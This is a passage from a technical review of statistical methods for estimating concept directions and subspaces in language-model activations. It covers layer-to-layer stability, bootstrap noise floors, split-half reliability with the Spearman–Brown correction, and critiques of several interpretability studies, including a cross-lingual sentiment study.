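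The main experiments evaluate the quality of the learned features. In GPT-2, the grouped autoencoder showed less absorption, a failure in which other dictionary entries encode part of what a single feature should. On a first-letter test, its full absorption rate was 8.7%, against 21.4% for the best standard autoencoder, though its reconstruction was slightly worse. In Mistral-7B, removing an activation's component in the month subspace cut the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. These results support treating months as a subspace, but they do not test the sample-size formula. That would require varying the number of activations and measuring the error of the estimated subspace.

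### Stability from layer to layer

Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Principal Paths*, study why a concept direction often looks similar at neighbouring layers. They stack n contrast vectors at each layer, without centring, and take the leading right singular vector as the concept direction. Each layer adds its output to its input, so the next layer's contrast vectors are the current ones plus a change. They approximate the layer by a linear map, split the map into an average over prompts and a prompt-specific part, and treat the prompt-specific part as the noise in Wedin's theorem.

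Their theorem has three conditions:

- The first singular value σ₁ is much larger than the second, σ₂.
- The prompt-specific changes scatter over many directions, so their covariance has a small operator norm η. They call this context incoherence.
- The nonlinear remainder is small, with an average squared length of at most ζσ₁².

The angle θ between the directions at adjacent layers then satisfies

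```
  sin θ  ≤  σ₁ · ( ω + √η + √ζ ) / γ
```

where γ is σ₁ − σ₂ at the later layer and ω is the sine of the angle by which the average map turns the direction.

The printed constants are unreliable. The term √η has the units of an activation while ω and √ζ are dimensionless, so rescaling the activations changes the bound without changing any angle. The matrix of prompt-specific changes has norm at most √(nη), not σ₁√η. The remainder term also needs a factor of √n, which is 8.9 for the 80 samples in the experiments, and the denominator should subtract the noise norm. The qualitative conclusion still holds, because a large singular-value gap and scattered changes do favour stability.

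Tian and colleagues measured four models on concept pairs from COCO, a dataset of captioned images, with 80 samples per concept. They repeated the measurement after adding the same long prefix to every prompt, which makes the prompt-specific changes more alike.

| Model | Adjacent-layer cosine | σ₁/σ₂ | Cosine, shared prefix | σ₁/σ₂, shared prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.853 | 1.83 | 0.793 | 1.33 |
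| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.847 | 1.76 | 0.763 | 1.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.881 | 1.67 | 0.795 | 1.29 |
| Wizard-Vicuna-30B | 0.785 | 1.59 | 0.705 | 1.36 |

Singular-value ratios of 1.6 to 1.8 are modest for a condition that requires σ₁ to be much larger than σ₂. They make σ₁/γ about 2.2 to 2.7, so the bound is informative only if the three terms in brackets sum to less than about 0.4. Tian and colleagues do not report the bound's value. They describe the shared-prefix result as evidence that context incoherence is necessary, but the cosines fell by only 0.06 to 0.09. They also acknowledge that the prefix changes the length and content of the prompts.

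Similarity between neighbouring layers does not establish stability across the whole model. A cosine of 0.85 corresponds to a turn of about 32°, which is roughly the total drift the paper estimates over 32 layers by assuming independent turns of 5.7° per layer. If the turns are independent, the measured cosine of 0.847 for Llama 3.1-8B gives an expected cosine between the first and last layers of 0.847^31, or about 0.006. The actual value may be much higher if later turns partly undo earlier ones, but only a direct comparison of distant layers would show this.

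The experiment is also a weak test of sampling error, because the directions at both layers are estimated from the same prompts. If a layer left every activation unchanged, the two estimated directions would have a cosine of exactly 1, however far both were from the population direction. The residual connection carries sampling errors forward along with the concept, so detecting them requires a second set of prompts.

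The measured ratios allow a rough calculation for the leading direction. Squaring them gives the ratio of the first two eigenvalues of the average outer product of the contrast vectors, 2.5 to 3.3. Ignoring its constant, the effective-rank formula then requires 8 to 11 times as many samples as the effective rank. With 80 samples, the Davis–Kahan bound would be informative only if the effective rank were below about 7 to 10, even if the sample ratios equaled the true ones.

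### A convergence test on real activations

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured sampling error in difference-of-means directions more directly, using activations from layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour dataset, it averaged 500 contrast vectors to get a reference direction and compared this with averages over smaller subsets. For most datasets, the cosine similarity to the reference exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

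The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, which raises the cosines. With S for the squared length of the true mean and T for the total variance, the expected cosine between an average over m pairs and one over all 500 is about

```
  cos  ≈  √( (S + T/500) / (S + T/m) )
```

Even with no concept signal (S = 0), this gives 0.45 for 100 pairs and 0.55 for 150. The observed cosines are far higher, so the directions are mostly signal. A cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs implies a T/S of about 24, about a tenth of the 256 in the earlier difference-of-means example. At that ratio, the cosine with the population direction is about 0.93 at 150 pairs and 0.95 at 250, the study's default.

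These figures assume independent pairs. If all 500 prompts in a dataset share a format, the subset and the reference contain the same format-related error, so comparing them cannot reveal it. The result also applies only to the average of the contrast vectors, which involves no eigengap, and not to their second or tenth principal component.

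## Bootstrap and subsampling estimates of stability

Most studies have only one set of prompts, so researchers estimate sampling error by resampling that set. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data as if they were the whole population. The bootstrap estimates small errors well. When errors are large, it makes a difference-of-means direction look more accurate than it is, and it can make principal components look less accurate than they are.

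### The procedure

For a dataset of n contrast pairs, the bootstrap has five steps.

1. Choose the unit to resample. This can be a single pair if the pairs are independent. If several pairs share a template or topic, the unit should be the whole template or topic.
2. Draw n units at random with replacement, where n is now the number of units. Some units appear several times in the new sample, and about 37% do not appear at all.
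3. Repeat the entire estimation on the new sample, including the centring, any filtering of components and the choice of k.
4. Measure the angle between the new estimate and the full-data estimate. For one direction this is a cosine, ignoring the sign if the direction is an eigenvector. For a subspace it is the set of k principal angles.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few hundred times and report the average and the spread. For a subspace, the largest angle belongs next to the overlap, because a high overlap can hide one lost direction.

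Step 3 matters because the component filter would vary with new prompts, and fixing it on the full data leaves that variation out of the resamples. Using more resamples reduces only the random error of the simulation. It cannot make up for a small dataset, because 10,000 resamples of 32 pairs still draw on the same 32 pairs.

Subsampling is a variant that draws fewer than n units without replacement, so no unit appears twice.

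### The noise floor of a difference-of-means direction

Recall that S is the squared length of the true mean contrast vector, and x is the expected squared length of the noise in the full-data average d̄. The squared length of d̄ is therefore about S + x. A bootstrap average d̄* equals d̄ plus new noise from the resampling. The total variance of the sample is close to that of the population, so the new noise also has a squared length of about x. It is nearly orthogonal to d̄, which gives

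```
  cos(d̄*, d̄)  ≈  √( (S + x) / (S + 2x) )
```

If there is no concept signal, S is zero, but the cosine between d̄ and d̄* is still √(1/2), or about 0.71, because both come from the same pairs and contain the same noise. A cosine of 0.71 is therefore not evidence of a stable direction, even though it is far above the value of about 0.016 for two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions.

The value 0.71 comes from how often each pair appears in a resample. Without a signal, the contrast vectors are nearly orthogonal, and d̄ weights them equally. The bootstrap average weights each vector by its number of draws, which has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 2, so the cosine between the two sets of weights is 1/√2. With 256 pairs of pure noise, about 95% of resampled directions have a cosine with d̄ between 0.68 and 0.74, a narrow range that could also be mistaken for precision.

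Let c be the average bootstrap cosine. Solving for the cosine between d̄ and the true direction gives

```
  cos(d̄, μ)  ≈  √( 2 − 1/c² )
```

Some studies compare resamples with each other instead of with the full-data estimate. If the typical cosine between a resample and the full-data estimate is c, the typical cosine between two resamples is c², because each resample has its own added noise.

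| Resample against full data | Resample against resample | Estimate against truth | Angle to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 | 90° |
| 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 65° |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 49° |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 29° |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 19° |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 8° |

Converting the bootstrap cosine to a cosine with the truth makes little difference above 0.95. Near the floor, the result is very sensitive to small changes in the bootstrap cosine. For example, 0.72 converts to 0.27, and 0.74 converts to 0.42. In the earlier example with 256 pairs and S = x = 16, the estimate is 45° from the truth, a cosine of 0.71, but its bootstrap cosine is 0.82.

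The bootstrap is not really necessary for an average, because the cosine c depends only on the ratio of x to ‖d̄‖², and a researcher can compute both directly. The conversion gives the same result as the formula √(1 − x/‖d̄‖²) from the discussion of sampling noise. Resampling is more useful for estimators that have no such formula.

Subsampling has a similar floor. If each subsample contains a fraction f of the pairs, its expected cosine with the full-data average is √((S + x)/(S + x/f)), which is √f for pure noise. Subsamples of half the data have the same floor as the bootstrap, and subsamples of 90% have an expected cosine of 0.95 even for pure noise.

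### When the conversion applies

The conversion assumes that the estimator is an average and that the noise spreads over many directions. If most of the noise variance lies along a few directions, the noise may be far from orthogonal to the true mean, and the conversion can be badly wrong for a particular dataset.

The conversion also assumes that the resampled units are independent. In the earlier dataset with 32 templates of eight pairs each, the true noise x is about 50 and the cosine with the truth is 0.49. Resampling single pairs ignores the variance shared within each template and adds noise of only about 16, so the bootstrap cosine is 0.90 and the conversion gives 0.87. Resampling whole templates adds noise of about 50, so the bootstrap cosine falls to about 0.75 and the conversion gives approximately the correct 0.49.

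Resampling templates cannot detect errors that all the templates share. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, compares vectors built for the same behaviour from seven prompt types, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or a prefilled answer. The vectors pointed in distinct directions, although they steered the model about equally well. Resampling within one prompt type would not have detected these differences.

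### Trained probes in the moral-knowledge study

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used the bootstrap to decide which layers of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, gave probe directions stable enough to trust. The study trained linear probes for six categories of moral concern, such as care and loyalty. Each probe learned to separate 32 moral sentences from 32 matched neutral ones using 2,048-dimensional activations. For each category and layer, the study resampled the 32 pairs 200 times, retrained the probe each time and measured the cosine between the new direction and the full-data direction. A direction counted as stable if its average cosine was above 0.8.

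In layers 0 to 5, the average cosines were between 0.74 and 0.80. Layers 6 to 15 passed the threshold, except for one category with a cosine of 0.792 at layer 8. If these had been difference-of-means directions, a cosine of 0.74 would correspond to a cosine of 0.42 with the true direction, and a cosine at the threshold would correspond to 0.66.

But the directions are the weight vectors of trained probes, which have a different noise floor. After a short run of plain gradient descent, a probe's direction is close to a difference of means, with a floor of 0.71. Long training moves the probe towards the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, which is affected by missing sentences but not by duplicates. An average resample contains 64% of the 32 pairs, so if the contrast vectors are pure noise of equal length, the expected cosine is √0.64 = 0.80, the same as the study's threshold.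 Reblitz-Richardson trained with Adam, which rescales each coordinate's step separately, and this could lower the floor.

Another result from the study suggests caution about conversions. At layer 7, the average cosine between the directions for different categories was 0.26 with the full data and about 0.24 in the resamples. If the resampling errors were independent across the six categories and each bootstrap cosine were about 0.85, the average would have fallen to about 0.19. The errors are therefore probably correlated, perhaps because all six probes depend on the same few high-variance coordinates.

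A researcher can measure the floor, the bootstrap cosine expected without a concept effect, by swapping the positive and negative labels in a random half of the pairs and rerunning the same bootstrap. The swap removes the concept's average effect and leaves most of the noise unchanged. The resulting floor is specific to the estimator, optimizer and sample size. A layer's direction is informative to the extent that its cosine exceeds this floor. High classification accuracy isn't a substitute for this check, since 64 points in 2,048 dimensions are almost always linearly separable whatever their labels.

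### Subsets of one dataset

Braun's convergence test, which the previous section used to estimate the accuracy of steering vectors, is a form of subsampling, so its noise floor is √f. Braun ran it on 36 behaviour datasets, with 25 random trials for each subset size. The smallest subsets had 15 of the 500 pairs, which gives a floor of 0.17, compared with 0.71 for a bootstrap of all 500.

The convergence speed varied between datasets. More steerable datasets, where the vector had larger effects on the model's answers, converged faster. They also had higher directional agreement, meaning that the individual contrast vectors had a higher average cosine with their mean. These two observations are closely related, because both depend on the ratio of total variance T to signal S. If a is the average cosine between a single contrast vector and the true mean, then approximately

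```
  T/S  =  1/a² − 1
```

With a = 0.5, T/S is 3, and 27 pairs are enough for a squared cosine of 0.9 with the true direction. With a = 0.2, T/S is 24, and the same accuracy takes 216 pairs. A small pilot dataset therefore gives a rough estimate of how many pairs a concept needs. The mean of a small pilot is noisy, so each contrast vector should be compared with the mean of the others.

In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the variation between resampled estimates to represent a concept as a distribution of vectors. Because the vector for a concept varies with both the data and the training, they train many linear probes for the same concept and fit a Gaussian distribution, which they call a Gaussian Concept Subspace, to the resulting vectors. Vectors drawn from it can then steer the model, for example towards an emotion.

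The Gaussian is a distribution over probe directions, not a concept subspace in the sense of a span of k directions. If the probes differ only because they saw different samples, its spread estimates sampling error and would shrink towards a single direction as the samples grew, even if the concept occupied several dimensions. The spread could also reflect differences in training that more data would not remove. Either way, a wide Gaussian does not show that the concept is multidimensional. Zhao and colleagues report that their vectors can balance steering performance and fluency, which suggests that the vectors are useful but does not show how many dimensions the concept has.

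### The bootstrap for principal components

*The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) summarizes classical results, including work by Beran and Srivastava, on when the bootstrap is valid for PCA. It is valid if the number of coordinates stays fixed while the sample grows and every population eigenvalue is distinct. If some eigenvalues are equal, subsampling can replace the bootstrap, but the subsamples must also be large relative to the number of coordinates. Activation data usually violate the size condition because they have thousands of coordinates and only hundreds of samples. Their trailing eigenvalues are also nearly equal, so the condition of distinct eigenvalues nearly fails for those directions.

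El Karoui and Purdom then studied the bootstrap when p/n is not small. They simulated datasets of 1,000 samples, varying one population eigenvalue and setting all the others to 1. They drew 999 bootstrap samples from each dataset. When the top eigenvalue was also 1 and the data were Gaussian, the bootstrap overestimated the variance of the largest sample eigenvalue fourfold at p/n = 0.1. At p/n = 0.5 it overestimated the variance by a factor of up to 60. With a top eigenvalue of 1 + 3√(p/n), well above the threshold for detecting it, the bootstrap estimate of the variance was still 1.5 times too large at p/n = 0.3 and 2.2 times too large at 0.5.

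The bootstrap also estimated the bias of the largest eigenvalue poorly, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Its estimates were accurate only when the top eigenvalue was far above the rest, and El Karoui and Purdom proved that the bootstrap distribution is correct in that case. Their results concern eigenvalues, not eigenvectors, and the ratios of p to n they studied are far below the 16 in this report's running example.

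The same problem can affect eigenvectors. In the running example with 256 pairs, a pair that appears four times in a resample adds about 64 to the variance along its own direction, as much as the single vector of double length in the discussion of heavy tails. A typical resample contains about five pairs that appear at least four times.

The leading concept direction has a sample eigenvalue of only 37.8, so the leading components of the resample mostly point along individual contrast vectors that were drawn more than once. These components overlap little with the full-data component, even though that component has a squared cosine of 0.53 with the true direction. The bootstrap therefore greatly understates the accuracy of this estimate, though it overstates the accuracy of a mean direction.

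The problem is smaller when the effective rank is low. With an effective rank of 21 and 100 pairs, a pair that appears four times adds about 0.84λ₁ along its own direction, which is less than the leading eigenvalue but could easily exceed the second or third. Subsampling avoids repeated pairs but reduces the sample size. In the running example, halving the sample to 128 pairs would reduce the first direction's squared cosine with the true direction from 0.53 to 0.35.

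Naumov, Spokoiny and Ulyanov (2017) report more favourable results in *Bootstrap confidence sets for spectral projectors of sample covariance*. A spectral projector is the projection matrix onto the subspace of a chosen eigenvalue. They multiply each observation's contribution to the covariance by a random weight with mean 1 and variance 1, instead of drawing samples with replacement. The distance between the reweighted projector and the sample projector approximates the unknown distance between the sample projector and the true one.

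In one of their simulations, the nominal 95% confidence sets had 96.1% coverage with 100 observations and 95.2% with 3,000. A second figure, apparently the spread of coverage between datasets, fell from 0.091 to 0.021. They found that the method works surprisingly well with about 300 or more observations, including cases with p > n.

These results are compatible with those of El Karoui and Purdom. A large p is not in itself a problem if most of the variance lies along a few directions, because the data are then effectively low-dimensional. The difficult case is a weak direction among thousands of others with similar variance. Before relying on a bootstrap of principal components, researchers should therefore check the effective rank and the eigenvalue gap after the last component kept.

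### Stability of the refusal subspaces

Sharma and colleagues used the bootstrap to check their two-dimensional subspaces for categories of refusal. For each resample they repeated the full pipeline, including removing the two pooled components most correlated with the model's decision to comply or refuse. The average overlaps at the eighth layer from the output were 0.686, 0.402 and 0.331 in three models. These were 707 to 1,464 times the overlap of random planes according to their results table, though the lower figure in their text is 663. They conclude that the subspaces are stable.

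| Model | Bootstrap overlap | Ratio to random planes in activation space | Ratio to random planes in the span of 100 pairs | Average overlap between categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.686 | 1,464 | 34 | 0.667 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.402 | 745 | 20 | 0.266 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.331 | 707 | 16 | 0.332 |

The absolute overlaps are much less impressive than the ratios. If a resample recovered one direction perfectly and lost the other completely, the overlap would be 0.5. The overlaps for Gemma and Mistral are below that. Their root-mean-square cosines are 0.63 and 0.58, or angles of 51° and 55°. The corresponding angle for Llama is 34°.

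Random planes in activation space are also the wrong baseline because, apart from the effect of removing the pooled components, every resampled subspace lies in the span of the category's centred contrast vectors. With at most 100 pairs, that span has at most 99 dimensions, compared with about 4,000 for the activation space. Two random planes in 99 dimensions have an expected overlap of 2/99, or about 0.02, which reduces the ratios to between 16 and 34. Fewer training pairs would reduce them further.

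Random planes from the span still set too low a baseline, because PCA favours the directions in which the sample happens to vary most, and all the resamples come from that sample. A stricter baseline would use simulated data with the same eigenvalues as the real data, except that the second and third would be equal. These data would have no true two-dimensional subspace to find, so their bootstrap overlap would show how much agreement the procedure produces by itself.

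The eigenvalues give another reason for doubt. Sharma and colleagues note that the leading eigenvalues are not well separated and conclude that a single direction would be unstable and a plane is more suitable. But for the plane to be stable, there must also be a gap between the second and third eigenvalues.

The last column of the table is the average overlap between different refusal categories in the last 12 layers, from the study's main comparison. In Llama and Mistral, two different categories overlap about as much as one category overlaps with its own resamples, so the differences between categories could be entirely due to sampling error. In Gemma, a category overlaps more with its own resamples than with other categories, which is some evidence of category-specific structure. The comparison is rough because the bootstrap overlaps come from a single layer and the bootstrap may be biased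 for principal components.

### Stability scores in Neural FOXP2

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a bootstrap score to help decide where to intervene in a model. Their method, Neural FOXP2, makes Llama-3 8B answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. It represents activations with learned features and selects those associated with the target language. It then computes the differences in feature values between English and target-language sentences with the same meaning, and uses the leading singular vectors of these differences as a steering subspace.

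The stability score of a layer is the median overlap between pairs of subspaces from different resamples of the matched sentences. Since both subspaces come from resamples, the floor for a single mean direction is 0.5² = 0.25, not 0.5. For such a direction, an overlap of 0.91 corresponds to a cosine of 0.98 with the true direction. This conversion is only a rough guide for a leading singular vector close to the mean difference, and it does not apply to later singular vectors.

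In the main results, the bootstrap stability is 0.91 for the full method, 0.41 for edits outside the chosen layers and 0.22 for edits to random features. The 0.22 is close to the floor of 0.25 for a pure-noise mean direction. The results also list 0.18 for a baseline that asks the model to answer in the target language, but this baseline has no steering subspace, so its score cannot have been computed as defined.

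As described, the resampling re-estimates only the subspace and keeps the selected features fixed, so the stability score leaves out uncertainty about which features to select. The score may also have no influence on the choice of layers. Saha and colleagues multiply each layer's stability by the share of variance that its subspace captures, then choose the contiguous block of layers with the largest sum of these products. Neither factor can be negative, so adding a layer never reduces the sum. Unless the block length is fixed, no other block can have a larger sum than the longest one.

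### Intervals for a difference between angles

The checks so far measure how reproducible one estimate is. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) instead put a confidence interval on the difference between two angles. They gave models the same facts about a small graph and asked two different questions, such as whether a path exists and whether a direct edge exists. For each question, they measured an influence profile of six numbers, describing how strongly selected parts of the model affect later parts, and an importance profile of four numbers, describing how much each part contributes to the correct answer. They wanted to know whether the influence profile rotates more between tasks than the importance profile does.

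The analysis used 10,000 bootstrap samples of whole vocabulary groups, which are sets of prompts that use the same invented names. Each of the four models had 16 groups of eight prompts. Every resample used the same groups for both profiles (a paired bootstrap), so variation that affects both angles equally cancels in the difference.

| Model | Influence angle minus importance angle | Confidence interval |
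|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.17° | 25.54° to 34.81° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.22° | 3.53° to 48.22° |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.98° | 5.35° to 26.42° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.83° | 0.07° to 3.51° |

This design also suits comparisons of layers or contexts, because the interval is for the quantity the claim is about. Separate intervals for the two angles would be less informative, since the angles are not independent. The bootstrap's high-dimensional problems are also much less serious here, because the profiles have only six and four entries.

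Bias in the angles also limits the intervals. An angle cannot be negative, so noise tends to increase it even if the two underlying profiles are identical. If the influence profile is noisier than the importance profile, the difference between the angles is biased upwards. This bias matters most for Falcon, where the difference is less than one degree.

The result also depends on which parts of the model the profiles include. One later site accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance profile, which keeps the importance angle small. When Mohapatra and Bassett left this site out of both profiles, all four intervals for the difference included zero.

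The influence measurements use activation directions that Mohapatra and Bassett estimated from four separate vocabulary groups and kept fixed in every resample. The intervals therefore describe variation between the evaluation prompts for those particular directions, and re-estimating the directions in each resample would probably widen them.

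## Split-half estimates of reproducibility

Every bootstrap sample shares prompts with the full dataset, so even pure noise gives a cosine similarity of about 0.71. Split-half agreement compares two estimates made from separate halves of the prompts. For a difference-of-means direction, pure noise then gives a similarity of about zero, and a formula converts the agreement between the halves into the accuracy of the full-data estimate.

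### The procedure

For n contrast pairs, a split-half estimate has five steps.

1. Group the pairs that share a topic, template or writer, and keep each group whole.
2. Assign the groups at random to two halves of about equal size.
3. Run the entire estimation on each half separately.
4. Measure the cosine between the two directions, keeping its sign.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for about 100 random divisions and average the cosines. The average, written r here, is the split-half agreement.

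As before, S is the squared length of the true mean contrast vector μ, and x is the expected squared length of the noise in the full-data average. Each half has n/2 pairs, so the noise in its average has a squared length of 2x. The two noise vectors are independent, and in high dimensions they are nearly orthogonal to each other and to μ. The dot product of the two averages is therefore about S, while each has a squared length of about S + 2x:

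```
  r  ≈  S / (S + 2x)
```

In the earlier example with 256 pairs and S = x = 16, r is 0.33.

Without a concept signal, S is zero and so is the expected agreement. The agreement in any one dataset still varies around zero, by an amount that depends on how many directions the noise occupies. If the noise has equal variance in all 4,096 directions, the cosine from a single division has a standard deviation of about 0.016. If the noise occupies only 20 directions, the standard deviation is about 0.22. Averaging over many divisions reduces the 0.22 only to about 0.16, because every division reuses the same pairs. An agreement of 0.2 could therefore be strong evidence of a signal in one dataset and compatible with noise in another.

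Keeping whole topics or templates together when splitting the data can change the result substantially. In the earlier dataset with 32 templates, the difference-of-means direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the truth. If each template contributes four of its eight pairs to each half, both halves contain the same template-related error, and r is 0.71. If each template is assigned to a single half, r is 0.14. Only the second value of r gives the correct estimate of 0.49.

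### From half the data to all of it

The agreement r describes estimates from n/2 pairs, but researchers normally use the direction estimated from all n. Two independent samples of the full size would have noise of squared length x instead of 2x, so their expected cosine is R = S/(S + x). The formula for r gives x/S = (1 − r)/(2r), and substituting this into R gives

```
  R  =  2r / (1 + r)
```

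This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published in separate papers in 1910 for scores on mental tests. R is the reliability ceiling, the cosine between the estimates from two full-size samples if both estimated the same true direction. The cosine between one full-size estimate and the true direction is √R, which is higher than R because only one of the two vectors contains noise.

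| Agreement of halves, r | Two full-size samples, R | Full sample against truth, √R | Angle to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 65° |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 35° |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 25° |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 19° |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 13° |

For a difference of means over independent pairs, splitting gives no information beyond the direct formula √(1 − x/‖d̄‖²). Splitting is useful when pairs are correlated within topics, because the direct formula would then need an estimate of that correlation. It also measures reproducibility for estimators that are not averages, such as trained probes, although the Spearman–Brown correction may then be inaccurate.

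The same reasoning gives the amount of data needed for a target squared cosine q with the truth. Measured in multiples of the half-sample, it is

```
  m  =  q·(1 − r) / ( r·(1 − q) )
```

With r = 0.33 and q = 0.9, m is 18, so the example would need 18 × 128 ≈ 2,300 pairs, as before.

### Correcting a comparison for attenuation

Noise also lowers the cosine between two different directions, A and B. If the sampling errors of the two estimates are independent, the observed cosine c is approximately

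```
  c  =  cos(A, B) · √( R_A · R_B )
```

where cos(A, B) is the cosine between the true directions. Dividing c by √(R_A·R_B) removes the effect of the noise. Spearman introduced this correction for attenuation in 1904. Suppose two directions have split-half agreements of 0.50 and 0.33, and their estimates have a cosine of 0.40. The reliabilities are 0.67 and 0.50, the ceiling is 0.58 and the corrected cosine is 0.69. The estimates are 66° apart, but the true directions are only about 46° apart.

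The correction fails when either agreement is near zero. Agreements of 0.02 and 0.05 may be indistinguishable in practice, but they give reliabilities of 0.04 and 0.10, so the corrected cosines differ by a factor of about 1.6. If one of the agreements is negative, the square root is undefined.

Errors that both estimates share cause the opposite problem, because they raise c without raising the ceiling. If the true directions are identical, both reliabilities equal R and a fraction κ of the sampling error is common to the two estimates, then

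```
  c  =  R + κ·(1 − R)
```

With κ = 1 the cosine is 1 however unreliable the directions are. This affects any comparison of two layers on the same prompts.

Shared errors cause the same problem in model evaluations. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, asked whether irrelevant text changes a model's accuracy most on questions where the model was already uncertain. Both quantities depend on the model's answers without the added text, so chance variation in those answers affects both. One estimate of their rank correlation from shared trials was 0.66, while computing the two quantities from disjoint trials gave 0.21.

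### Sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, applied the split-half procedure to sentiment in English and in Hausa and Yoruba, two West African languages. They had 100 contrast pairs per language, four on each of 25 topics. Each pair consists of a pleased and an annoyed message about the same subject. They ran the texts through three sizes of Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B and 12B) and AfroLlama V1, and computed difference-of-means directions from the activation at the final token.

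For each model and language, the study used ten topics only to choose the layer with the highest split-half agreement, subject to a check on sentence length. It then measured agreement at that layer on the other 15 topics, averaged over 100 random splits into seven and eight topics (28 and 32 pairs). Measuring agreement on the original ten topics would have overstated reproducibility, because the layer was chosen from several dozen for its high agreement on them.

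Said and colleagues also trained a logistic regression probe on the 40 layer-selection pairs and tested it on the 60 evaluation pairs. The table gives the agreement and the probe accuracy at the same layer for texts by native speakers.

| Model | English agreement | English accuracy | Hausa agreement | Hausa accuracy | Yoruba agreement | Yoruba accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 | 0.983 | 0.703 | 0.767 | 0.101 | 0.625 |
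| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 | 1.000 | 0.762 | 0.808 | 0.399 | 0.683 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 | 0.992 | 0.598 | 0.808 | 0.185 | 0.625 |
| AfroLlama V1 | 0.737 | 0.967 | 0.589 | 0.867 | 0.329 | 0.742 |

Split-half agreement was 0.737–0.870 in English, 0.589–0.762 in Hausa and 0.101–0.399 in Yoruba. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, the directions estimated from all 15 topics are about 15° to 23° from the true directions in English, 22° to 31° in Hausa and 41° to 65° in Yoruba.

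The lowest figure, 0.101 for Yoruba in E2B, has a 95% interval from −0.100 to 0.302. At the upper end, the estimated direction would be 47° from the truth, and at zero it would carry no information. The intervals come from leaving out one topic at a time, with the layer held fixed. In synthetic data, intervals computed this way contained the true value 93.3% to 99.7% of the time.

Yet the probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of the Yoruba messages correctly, which is above chance (interval 54.2% to 71.7%). A direction can be far from the true one and still separate the classes, because it only has to capture enough of the signal. Noise in the rest of the estimate also lowers split-half agreement. In the earlier example with S = 16 and unit variance in every coordinate, new contrast vectors have a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 1 along an estimated direction whose cosine with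 the true direction is 0.43. That direction would therefore identify the positive member of a new pair 96% of the time.

The probes' weight vectors were less reproducible than the differences of means. For English in E2B, agreement between halves of the data was 0.516 for probe weights and 0.858 for mean differences. Mean differences had higher agreement in all 23 combinations of model, language and token choice that the study could compare, and the interval for the difference in agreement excluded zero in 17 of them. The comparison somewhat favours mean differences because the study chose layers for the agreement of their mean differences. The study also used the same regularization strength for every probe.

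The planning formula gives a rough estimate of how many topics each language would need to reach a squared cosine of 0.9 with the truth. A language with an agreement of 0.870 would need about 10 topics, one with 0.399 about 100, and one with 0.101 about 600. The estimate of 600 is little more than a guess because the interval around 0.101 includes zero.

### How much the agreement depends on the division of topics

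Said and colleagues repeated the analysis with 20 different splits of the topics between layer selection and evaluation. English ranked above Hausa and Hausa above Yoruba in all 77 cases with a usable result for all three languages. In the other three cases, no Yoruba layer passed the length check. With mean pooling, which averages the activations of all tokens instead of taking the last one, the order held in 56 of 65 complete cases.

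The individual values were much less stable than the order. For Yoruba in E2B, agreement ranged from −0.117 to 0.275 over 18 usable allocations, and the selection rule chose 12 different layers. For English in the same model, the range was 0.826 to 0.892. The main allocation happened to give the highest Hausa agreement of all 20 allocations in three of the four models. The Hausa medians were 0.484 to 0.659, compared with 0.589 to 0.762 for the main allocation. All 20 allocations reuse the same 25 topics, so their spread leaves out the variation that new topics would add.

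The ranking of three languages cannot identify a cause. Yoruba has the most tokens per word and English the fewest, but Said and colleagues point out that the number of tokens per word also varies with the amount of training text and the language family. The three writers for each language also covered separate blocks of topics, so topic and writer effects are confounded.

### A reproducible direction for sentence length

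High agreement means that both halves lead to the same direction, but that direction may represent something other than the concept. For Yoruba in AfroLlama with mean pooling, layer 2 had the highest agreement on the selection topics, at 0.943. Its supposed sentiment direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separates long texts from short ones. This could happen if messages with one sentiment tend to be longer than those with the other. More data would make such a direction more reproducible.

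The study excluded these cases by considering only layers where the length and sentiment directions had an absolute cosine below 0.15. No layer of AfroLlama qualified for Yoruba with mean pooling in the main allocation. Raising the limit to 0.20 admitted layer 32, where agreement on the evaluation topics was 0.385. Across four limits between 0.10 and 0.25, the selected layer or whether any layer qualified changed for eight of the 24 combinations, so the results depend on the limit. This check also covers only the confounds that the researcher thinks to test.

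### Translated texts above the ceiling

The study also compared the native-text direction with directions from translated texts, using √(R_A·R_B) as an attenuation reference. The three sets of translated texts were human translations from English, machine translations from English, and the native sentences machine-translated into English and back.

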